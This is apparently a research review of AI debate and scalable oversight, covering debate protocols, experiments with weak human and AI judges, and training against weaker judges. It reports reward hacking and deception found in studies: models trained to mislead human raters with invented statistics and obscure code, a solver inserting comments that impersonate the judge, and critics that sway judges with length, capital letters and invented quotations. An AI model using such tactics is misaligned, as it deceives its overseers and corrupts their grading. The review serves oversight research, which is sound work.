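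The judge makes only a fixed number of judgements, however long the argument is. With a contract, for instance, she might read a few sentences, and the same number whether the contract is ten pages or a thousand. Alice can no longer use her trick with the ranges, because she would have to write out the division by every possible factor, and there are far too many.

The drawback is that somebody has to write everything out. In the software example, the AI system that wrote the change would have to explain how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. This saves the judge time but takes a great deal of the debaters' time. It also removes much of debate's appeal, which was that the two sides could go straight to the point in dispute and skip the rest.

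### Letting Bob give probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, which the same researchers introduced in 2025, again lets the debaters leave things unsaid. When Alice breaks her claim into parts, Bob estimates how likely each part is to be true, instead of having to find the flaw. Alice must then choose one of his estimates and say whether it's too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. She gains only if she's right about the direction of his error, and the amount depends on the size of the error.

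In the factoring example, Bob can say that each of the ten ranges has a 90 percent chance of containing no factor. Alice doesn't know which range he's badly wrong about, so she will probably pick one that really has no factor, where his estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If she repeats the trick on that range, his next estimates will be off by only about one point, so her false argument gains her almost nothing.

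Bob needs more computing power than Alice for this. The amount required by Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof includes a factor of 2³*ᵠ*, where *q* is the number of parts in each split. That factor is 64 for two parts but about a billion for ten, so in practice each split could have only a few parts.

Some true arguments would also lose. Suppose Alice is right, but her argument has ten parts that must all be true. If Bob says each is 90 percent likely and treats them as independent, the chance that all ten are true is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts barely change the conclusion. If a true claim has no stable argument, the judge will reject it. The researchers regard this as erring on the side of safety. Rejecting true claims is safer than accepting false ones, but it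 would make the system less useful.

Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found an error in the original version's main theorem, caused by its definition of stability, and corrected it in a revision in July 2026. The corrected theorem still protects against dishonesty only on average over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee that Bob can win on any particular one.

### Letting Bob reject a fragile argument

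In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler method that does give a guarantee for each question. Alice breaks her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can then either choose a part at random for further debate or show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses immediately.

Suppose Alice says that most of the 90 published papers on a subject support a certain statistical assumption, and lists 60 that she says do. If most of them don't, then at most 45 papers support it, so at least 15 of the 60 on her list don't. Bob doesn't have to know which ones. If he picks a paper from her list at random, he has at least a one in four chance of picking one that doesn't support the assumption.

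But if Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single false one is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob would have only a one in 50 chance of finding it. Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity by a number *ρ* (rho), which is 4 for the claim about 60 papers and 50 for the claim about 50. Everyone agrees on a limit for *ρ* beforehand, and Alice loses if she goes over it.

With this rule, Bob can defeat the argument about prime numbers. All ten of Alice's ranges have to be free of factors, so *ρ* is 10. If the limit is 4, he can reject her argument without finding the factor.

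If the debate lasts *d* rounds, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/*ρᵈ*. With *ρ* = 4 and three rounds, that's one in 64, which is too low to rely on, but they can repeat the debate. About 190 debates, each ending in one human judgement, would catch Alice with 95 percent probability. If each claim had 90 parts, checking everything after three rounds would instead take 90³, or 729,000, judgements.

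The method saves little when a single bad step can ruin the whole argument, as in a mathematical proof. Alice could split a proof of a million steps in half, then split one of the halves, and so on for 20 rounds. *ρ* would be only 2 in each round, but Bob's chance of ending up at the one bad step would be 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, which is no better than if he picked a step at random.

Honesty is each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable than in prover-estimator debate, where Bob's winning strategy depends on what Alice does.

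They also prove that nobody can do much better without assuming something about how people reach their judgements. If the only way to learn about human judgement is to ask for judgements, Bob and the judge together need roughly *ρᵈ* of them to find a flaw, whatever method they use. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could read the "code" behind human judgement, but they think some weaker assumption about it might help.

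*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes removing the opponent and having a single AI system prove its answer to the judge. One version works when the answer would stay the same even if a small share of the human judgements behind it were wrong. This restriction is similar to stability, so removing the opponent doesn't make fragile arguments any easier to check.

### When the judge is wrong

None of these methods corrects a judge who is mistaken about the last step. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that the formal work on debate treats human judgements as defining what is correct. If those judgements are wrong, a debate can follow all the rules and still end in the wrong answer.

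People make mistakes even on simple checks. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.

More checks don't necessarily help. Suppose an AI system says that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser checks entries at random and rejects the schedule as soon as one fails. In this invented example, a tenth of the entries in a bad schedule have conflicts. She never misses a conflict, but she wrongly sees one in 2 percent of the conflict-free entries she checks.

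| Number of checks | Chance that she accepts a bad schedule | Chance that she accepts a good schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 53% | 90% |
| 20 | 8% | 67% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 36% |

Each check makes the judge less likely to accept a bad schedule but more likely to reject a good one. Cross-examination largely avoids this problem because she makes only one check. If she misjudges a random 2 percent of steps, she'll decide about 2 percent of debates wrongly.

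Systematic errors are much worse. Suppose the judge always misjudges one kind of step, which makes up 2 percent of all steps, and gets the rest right. Alice can put her error in a step of that kind in every debate, and she'll always win, because the judge won't believe Bob even when he points to the right step. Training would reward this, as it did with the robot hand.

A stable argument offers some protection against the judge's mistakes. If 60 out of 90 papers support a claim, the judge can be wrong about a few of them without changing the result. But the result could change if she's wrong about all 20 papers that use a certain method. The AI Security Institute asks whether developers should give more weight to judgements that people are confident about. This would help if confident judges were usually right, but it would make things worse where they were confidently wrong. Another suggestion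 is to label the result of a debate uncertain whenever a small share of wrong judgements could change it, but developers would still have to make an assumption about how often people are wrong.

How much this matters depends on whether a good opponent can talk a judge out of a mistaken belief. The title of *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) suggests a pessimistic answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which includes a study of 507 people, gives more reason for hope about human judges than about the weaker AI models that might replace them.

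## Whether weaker judges decide better with AI help

Researchers can measure whether AI help makes a judge more accurate if they already know the answers to the questions. They give each question to a judge who can't reliably answer it alone, let a stronger AI system advise, argue or criticise, and count how often the judge answers correctly. To make the judge weaker than the helper, researchers have hidden a text from the judge that the helper can read, given the judge little time, chosen people who don't know the subject, or used a smaller model as the judge.

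The judge's score means little without a comparison. Researchers can compare it with the judge's score without help, or with the score under consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. The second comparison tests whether an opponent adds anything, since a judge might gain from hearing any well-informed speaker.

But consultancy can be easy for debate to beat. In many experiments, researchers pick the consultant's side at random, so it argues for the wrong answer half the time. If there are two possible answers, a judge who always believes the consultant will do no better than chance. In open consultancy, the AI argues for whichever answer it has reached. If it is right 80 percent of the time, a judge who always believes it will also be right 80 percent of the time, which is much harder for debate to beat.

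### Sandwiching

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than laypeople but worse than experts, so its ability lies between theirs. The laypeople try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help; in Cotra's example, they want medical advice. Experts mark the results only at the end. The laypeople are in much the same position as the overseers of a superintelligence, except that experts can tell them afterwards where they went wrong.

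Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022. Participants chatted with a language model that often made mistakes, then answered multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. Others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes per question.

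| Share of answers that were right | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, at its best | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, or readers with enough time (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People who used the model did better than either people or the model alone. They learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic. Some asked it whether each possible answer was true or false, starting a new conversation each time, to see whether it contradicted itself. For questions about the stories, they asked for a quotation that supported an answer and searched the text for it, which took far less time than reading the story.

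They were also too sure of themselves. When Bowman and colleagues combined the participants' exam answers, the group was 99 percent confident in 84 of them, but only 81 percent of those were right. Participants sometimes accepted a false claim because it sounded plausible and they didn't know enough to question it.

Only ten people took part in the experiment, and Bowman and colleagues left out the best unaided performer on each task. Those two had scored 84 and 89 percent, so they weren't weak overseers. The participants also saw the right answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Overseers of a superintelligence often wouldn't have this feedback.

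### Debates about a hidden text

Early research on debate used the same collection of stories, and in 2022 short debates failed to help people answer questions about them. Michael and colleagues (2023) then let debaters read a story that the judge couldn't see, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Zhang and colleagues attribute many of the mistakes in the consultancies to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger AI models also helped weaker AI judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

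Kenton and colleagues (2024) included tasks in mathematics, code and logic where the judge could see the whole problem. On these tasks, judges who saw a debate didn't consistently do better than judges who answered alone.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that debaters in the earlier experiments helped partly by finding evidence, not by making arguments easier to check. A judge who can't see a story may need only one sentence from it, which she can understand as well as the debater who quotes it. But the overseer of a superintelligence might have every relevant document and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Experiments in which the judge sees everything are therefore a better test of whether a weaker judge can oversee a stronger system.

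### A critic that is better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues ran such an experiment with AI judges. They used 976 programming problems, which they could mark by running hidden tests, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must work out an abstract rule and produce exactly the right grid.

Elasky and colleagues had a strong model, the proposer, solve a problem and defend its solution. A critic running on the same model said whether it agreed and argued for its view. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, they used open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

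They scored the judges by macro-F1, because a judge can do well on simple accuracy by approving nearly everything. Suppose, in an invented example, that 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that approves all 100 is 70 percent accurate without having checked anything. Its F1 score for correct solutions is

2 × (correct solutions it approved) / (all solutions it approved + all correct solutions),

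which is 2 × 70 / (100 + 70), or 0.82. The F1 score for wrong solutions has the same form but counts the solutions the judge rejects. This judge rejected none, so it scores zero. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, 0.41. A judge that approves 60 of the 70 correct solutions and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones scores 0.86 and 0.67, for a macro-F1 of 0.76.

The table shows how much debate raised the judge's macro-F1 above its score with consultancy. A point is one hundredth.

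| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Solved alone by the stronger model | Solved alone by the judge | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points |
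| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

Debate clearly helped in three pairings. The small differences in the other two could be due to chance, and debate is unlikely to have helped by more than about five points there.

The size of the gain depended partly on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased, which seems to have led it to reject correct solutions when it heard only the proposer. When Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a simpler prompt, the gain with Qwen3.5-122B as the debater fell to 7.3 points. So about half of debate's advantage in that pairing came from the original prompt making consultancy less accurate. They didn't repeat the puzzles with the simpler prompt, and because there were only 120 puzzles, the true gains on them could be anywhere from about 6 to 26 points.

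Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic and the unaided judge were about equally good at this, so the critic had little to add. The stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, so that alone wasn't enough for debate to help.

The judge then had to test what the critic said. Elasky and colleagues reviewed debates in which the judge had reached the right verdict, to see whether it had worked through the problem itself. In the pairings that gained, the judge had done so in at least 91 percent of these debates. The gpt-oss-20B judge worked through the problem itself in 82 percent of consultancies but only 31 percent of debates. When a critic was present, it mostly summarised what the two sides had said.

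These explanations are tentative because there were only five pairings. Both conditions held in the same three pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The pairings that gained also had the most capable models.

Debate helped mainly by reducing how often judges approved wrong solutions. In the pairings where it helped, the share of wrong solutions they approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct ones they rejected barely changed. This is the more useful improvement if developers want to use the verdicts as rewards, because approving a wrong solution rewards a model for bad work, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. Elasky and colleagues didn't train a model on their judges' verdicts, but Kenton and colleagues did train one on verdicts in a separate experiment in 2026.

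Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement. In the pairings that gained, judges who saw only that statement reached the same verdict as those who saw the whole debate 94 to 99 percent of the time. Once a critic names an input that makes a program fail, the judge has what it needs. Developers could therefore save money on such tasks by asking for only one critique. But the result is little evidence about the long exchanges in the theory of debate, which are meant for disputes that a single objection can't settle.

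Elasky and colleagues also replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. The gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge scored much higher than the weaker one without a critic, but no higher with one. In the pairings where debate helped, it brought the judge to about the critic's own level, within three points.

Developers could ask the critic for a verdict, so they need the weaker judge only if they suspect that the critic might lie. But nobody had trained these critics to deceive, and each was free to agree with the proposer. The experiment shows that a weak judge can use an honest expert's help, which is easier than resisting a dishonest one.

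### Critiques for human reviewers

If one critique is often enough, a human overseer could ask an AI system to list the faults in a piece of work. Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics also reported flaws that weren't there. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but produced work that was harder to criticise. Whether a person with an AI critic can keep up with larger models therefore depends partly on whether the models' skill as critics grows faster than the difficulty of criticising their work.

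For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked several AI systems to find them. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30, but together the systems found 93, so an overseer would do better with several different AI systems than with one.

Litvak had created all seven errors that every system missed by deleting information from a paper. Such omissions are hard to spot because they leave no false sentence to object to. They are also an obvious way for a system to mislead a reviewer. The agent in Li and colleagues' example misled its readers this way by reporting only its most surprising result.

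Litvak didn't count false alarms, and a critic that objected to every sentence would have found nearly all the planted errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals, gives some idea of how common false alarms are. About 92 percent of the top-rated human reviewers' points were correct, compared with about 82 to 86 percent for the three AI reviewers. The AI reviewers raised more significant issues, but roughly one in six of their objections was mistaken, and an editor would have to work out which.

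Neither study measured whether the critiques led anyone to a better decision. AI help can also make decisions worse. Zhang and colleagues describe a fact-checking experiment in which explanations from language models helped people work faster but led them to accept wrong answers that seemed convincing.

### People who start with a false belief

A judge may already hold a mistaken belief that a dishonest debater can exploit. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct such beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each pair with one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological developments they expected most people to know little about.

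One of these topics was supersonic aircraft. Participants first said whether they believed people had built aircraft able to fly faster than sound. They then chose between two statements about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that it had paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable. Participants rated their confidence, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

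Carro and colleagues wanted about half the judges to start with the false general belief, and removed some participants at random where the groups were uneven. They also wrote the false statements to fit the false beliefs. The judges' low starting score therefore reflects the experiment's design and isn't an estimate of what the public knows.

In all, 507 people took part in five experiments. The main result on debate comes from 92 of them, and the result on consultancy from another 80.

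| Number of judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 38 of 92 (41.3%) | 41 of 80 (51.3%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Right afterwards | 53 of 92 (57.6%) | 39 of 80 (48.8%) |

Debate and consultancy each led about a fifth of the judges to switch from wrong to right, but only four people switched from right to wrong after debate, compared with 18 after consultancy. Hearing an opponent seems to have protected people who were already right. The consultants argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, so we would expect this result if people tend to believe a lone speaker.

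Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, although they were no more accurate. With debate, it rose from 58 to 68. Consulting a single AI adviser may therefore make people more certain without making their answers more accurate.

There is good evidence that debate helped these judges, since the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear that they did better than guessing, which would give 50 percent. They scored 57.6 percent, but with only 92 judges, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 47 and 67 percent.

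Among the 45 judges who started with a false general belief, the number who chose the true statement rose from 9 to 20, still less than half. Among the 47 who started with a true belief, the number rose from 29 to 33. Neither change is statistically significant on its own. If developers used verdicts like these as rewards, they would reward the false statement about four times in ten.

Combining the judges' answers helped somewhat. Carro and colleagues put judges who had read the same debate into groups of three and took a majority vote, which was right 62.5 percent of the time. Giving confident judges more weight raised this to 65.3 percent. But groups in which most members had started with the false belief were right only 41.7 percent of the time, since a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share. Letting judges discuss the debate made them more confident but not more accurate.

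These results also bear on the AI Security Institute's question of whether confident judgements deserve more weight. After a debate, judges whose confidence was at least 75 were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all judges. This supports giving confident judgements more weight after a debate, but doing so would be risky after a consultancy, where confidence rose but accuracy didn't.

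### AI models as judges

Developers also use AI models as judges, so Carro and colleagues had several weaker models judge the same kind of debate. The results were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though this could be chance, and three other commercial models changed little. After reading the debates, the small open model Gemma-3-4B did no better than guessing, falling from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

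The commercial models' training data probably included many of the facts, which left debate little room to help them. Carro and colleagues therefore also instructed the models to hold either the true or the false general belief. When assigned the false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5 to 20.2 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent. The researchers told the judges both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave them strong reasons. A model that didn't change its answer may have been following the first instruction, so these results are weak evidence about whether debate can correct a model's real mistakes.

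Panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on an answer, their accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent during the discussion, because judges in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer even when their own was right. The accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed models rose from 58 to 64 percent, which is consistent with the worry that copies of a model share its faults.

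AI judges may have gained more in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues because they could check claims about a program by tracing what it does with a particular input. But when one debater says that Concorde began commercial service in 1976 and the other says that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, a judge who doesn't know the history can only decide which sounds more believable. The two experiments differed in many other ways, so this explanation needs a direct test.

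### How close these tasks come to superintelligence

Experimenters could mark the judges in all these studies only because they knew the right answers, so none of the tasks was beyond human ability. Many of the judges were also close to being able to find the answers themselves. The AI judges in the code experiment could solve more than half the problems on their own, and the participants who read debates about supersonic aircraft could have looked up the answer in a few minutes if the rules had allowed it. A superintelligence, by contrast, might use concepts that its overseer couldn't learn in a lifetime.

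The experiments also used questions with one right answer, so they don't show whether debate would help with a choice such as how to reform pensions.

Bowman and colleagues' standard for success requires non-experts to oversee a model correctly on the first attempt, without feedback from experts, across a wide range of tasks and with increasingly capable models. No experiment described here meets that standard. A convincing experiment would also need debaters trained to win from either side, and judges who couldn't do the task even with plenty of time.

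Researchers could now test this with mathematics. They could take proofs that Lean has already checked, write them out in ordinary language, and have a strong model hide an error in half of them. People without the training to follow the proofs would then judge debates about which ones were sound. If they were right 95 percent of the time, and a debater couldn't find a pattern in their mistakes, it would be hard to argue that oversight must fail once a system exceeds its overseers. If their accuracy fell towards 50 percent as the debaters improved, debate would have failed in a subject where every step is either right or wrong, and there would be little reason to expect it to work on less clear-cut questions such as pension policy.

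## Whether training against a weaker judge rewards the right answers

The judges in the experiments so far judged AI systems that never changed. In training, a model changes after every batch of attempts, perhaps thousands of times, so any kind of wrong answer that gets past the judge becomes more common. A judge that does well on a model's early answers may do badly on its later ones.

Suppose a judge favours confident answers. The model earns 1 when the judge approves its answer and 0 otherwise.

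| | Cautious wording | Confident wording |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that the judge approves | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong answers that the judge approves | 20% | 60% |
| Average reward for a model that is right 70% of the time | 0.69 | 0.845 |

The model gains about 0.15 in reward by sounding confident, without answering any more questions correctly. To gain as much while staying cautious, it would have to raise its accuracy from 70 to 92 percent, which is much harder to learn. Confident wording also halves a correct answer's advantage over a wrong one in the chance of winning approval, from 70 percentage points when both are cautious to 35 when both are confident.

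Testing the judge beforehand might not reveal the problem. If one in twenty of the model's early answers were confident, the judge would be right about 87 percent of the time. Once all the model's answers were confident, the judge would be right less than 79 percent of the time.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that human raters often prefer a confident answer that is slightly wrong to an accurate one full of hedges, and that training on their choices teaches models to assert things rather than hedge.

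### Human judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how this kind of training affects people's judgement. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Then 35 experienced readers and ten programming students judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The readers had three minutes per question and the students had ten, and both earned more for correct verdicts.

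Wen and colleagues used automatic stand-ins for the human judges to give rewards during training. For the stories, they tried two reward predictors, one built from human verdicts on the same task and one from general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because the students mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

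| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on the same task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. Before training, the story model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed its mistakes. After training, it argued consistently, chose quotations that suited its answer and invented convincing statistics. The programming model wrote tangled code, so the students relied even more on their simple tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them.

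When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The flawed reward therefore seems to have taught the other models to mislead. The readers were short of time and had no help, so the experiment doesn't show that a well-supported overseer would do as badly. But the problem doesn't seem limited to one experiment. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a model that got the top rating for more than 80 percent of its responses after similar training, while its use of empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language became more common.

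### AI judges

An AI judge can read every attempt, but a model can learn to exploit its mistakes too. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained very small models on school arithmetic problems, using larger models as judges. In one pairing, the share of the model's answers that the judge accepted rose from 57 to 91 percent, while the share that were right fell from 33 to 25 percent.

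In another case, the model had to add up the pictures drawn by three people. It correctly worked out that they had drawn 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A judge nearly five times its size accepted the answer. The error was an arithmetic slip in fluent working, with no sign of a trick, and training on such verdicts does not discourage such mistakes.

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were generally fooled less by the end of it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which of a judge's known flaws a model will exploit, so that developers can screen judges before using them. Screening would help with flaws people have already noticed.

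### Training a critic alongside the solver

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that an opponent can slow this process down. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge, which they kept unchanged. The judge could solve about 67 percent of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that rate and soon exceeded it.

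Kenton and colleagues knew the answers, but withheld them from the judge and used them only to measure progress. They compared two ways of training on the judge's verdicts:

- The model worked alone. It wrote a solution, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The reward was the share of votes in favour.
- The model debated a critic, which read the solution and wrote a short critique before the judge voted. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model played both parts and trained on both.

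They also trained a model directly on the true answers. Developers can't do this when nobody knows the answers, but it gave a rough upper limit on how well the other two methods could perform.

To track the judge's reliability, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no connection with the truth. If the judge approves *a* correct solutions and *c* wrong ones, and rejects *b* wrong solutions and *d* correct ones, the coefficient is

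(*ab* − *cd*) / √((*a* + *c*)(*a* + *d*)(*b* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge approves 60 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.52. After some training, 70 of 100 solutions are still correct, but the judge now approves 66 of the correct ones and 24 of the wrong ones. The coefficient falls to 0.22, while the solver's reward rises from 0.70 to 0.90.

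The solver that worked alone followed this pattern. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy on new problems peaked and then fell as the judge's verdicts became less reliable. The solver had learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or an opponent. About 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments by 30 percent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 percent. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

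With a critic, the judge stayed reliable much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing. Late in training the solver still skipped steps and occasionally claimed that a problem was flawed, but it didn't impersonate the judge.

### How much the critic helped

The table shows the highest accuracy that each kind of training reached on new problems.

| Training | Peak accuracy |
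|---|---|
| One model alone, with the judge's verdicts | 72.6% |
| Debate, with the judge's verdicts | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate gained 2.1 percentage points over the lone model, and true answers gained 4.7. The share of the gap that debate recovered is therefore

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7,

or about 45 percent.

That percentage is uncertain because Kenton and colleagues trained on true answers only once, compared with four runs for debate and three for the lone model. If another run on true answers had peaked one point lower, debate would have recovered about 57 percent of the gap, and if it had peaked one point higher, about 37 percent. They put the probability that debate has a higher peak than the lone model at 99.87 percent, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

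The peaks also understate the practical advantage of debate, because with debate it matters much less when a developer stops training. Kenton and colleagues could find the lone model's peak only because they had the answers. A developer without them would see the reward rising and keep training long after accuracy had started to fall.

However, debate took longer to reach its peak because the team made each update smaller to keep training stable and used only about half of each batch to improve the solutions.

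### Weaker judges and other variations

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Without a critic, the solver fooled this judge sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver answer the critic raised the solver's accuracy further, nearly to the level it had reached with the normal judge and a critic. This extra turn had made no difference with the normal judge. A weak judge may therefore benefit more from a longer debate, as the theory suggests. The exchanges were often ugly, though, with the critic inventing quotations from the solution and the solver answering with accusations in capital letters.

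In another test, Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, and sometimes revealed this by writing that it was supposed to be wrong. With training, it soon learned to ignore the instruction and reached roughly the usual peak accuracy. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. The researchers consider this a fairly mild test, because a model that had learned to mislead people during training might not stop so easily.

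Simpler remedies failed. When the judge chose between two solutions instead of assessing one, the solver learned to exploit it even faster. Making the solver number its steps and keep each one short led to a lower peak and a steeper fall.

A model trained on true answers earned much more reward on problems it had practised than on new ones, but the difference was far smaller for a model trained with a judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a trick for fooling the judge works on almost any problem, whereas much mathematical skill applies only to certain kinds. If so, a model could learn the trick from a few badly judged problems and use it everywhere, which may explain why reward hacking spreads so easily.

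It isn't clear whether the critic has to learn as well. In Kenton and colleagues' early trials, critics that didn't train gave no improvement over the solver alone. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) suggests that the critic may not have to learn. Its researchers generated 50 solutions to each question and favoured the ones the judge rated highest, without training any model. On coding questions, this lowered accuracy when the judge saw only the solutions, but raised it when the judge also saw a critique. Favouring the most effective critiques as well made almost no difference. But training, unlike choosing among existing answers, can uncover tricks that the model almost never tries at first, so the critic may need to improve once the solver starts finding them.

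### When the critic fools the judge

Kenton and colleagues got these results only after restricting the critic. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. The team fixed this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reducing the reward for longer ones. They think that in debate training the players will fool the judge unless developers restrict them in some similar way.

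A word limit also restricts honest critics, because a subtle mistake in a long proof may take more than 150 words to explain. This will happen more often as the work gets harder. Even with a limit, critics used bold type and capital letters and insisted that trivial ambiguities were fatal.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton aren't very worried about a dishonest critic, since developers would discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer. That is reasonable as long as the solver still loses more reward for real mistakes than for imaginary ones. But the critic has trouble convincing the judge of the truth. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used true answers to train critics. A critic learned fairly well to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have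 been too hard to persuade, or its votes too erratic for the critic to learn from.

### Accuracy that rose while the judge got worse

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, with a less encouraging result for the judge. The solver's accuracy rose throughout training, and with a weak judge it rose more with debate than without. But in the longer version of the debate, the judge began rejecting correct solutions after about 50 training steps. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. Sometimes it agreed with the solver in its first turn, then attacked the solution in its last, when the solver could no longer reply.

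The solver could keep improving under a judge that rejected so many correct solutions because this kind of training compares attempts at the same problem with one another. Suppose four of eight attempts are correct, and the judge gives them an average reward of 0.20, compared with 0.04 for the wrong ones. The overall average is 0.12, so correct attempts score 0.08 above it and wrong ones 0.08 below. Training still favors correct solutions, even though the judge rejects four out of five of them. The solver would stop learning if the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected right and wrong solutions equally often.

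The two experiments differed in several ways.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Solver and critic | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same model as the solver |
| Problems | Hard enough to leave plenty to learn | Easier, and largely solved at the start |
| Longest critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or several hundred words |
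| Private reasoning | Longer | At most 768 tokens |
| Runs | Four with debate | One of each kind |

The length of the critiques is the most likely explanation, because Kenton and colleagues' own critic overwhelmed the judge when they let it write freely. The judge's weakness probably mattered too, because when Wells and colleagues used the stronger judge, it went wrong in the same way but more slowly and less severely.

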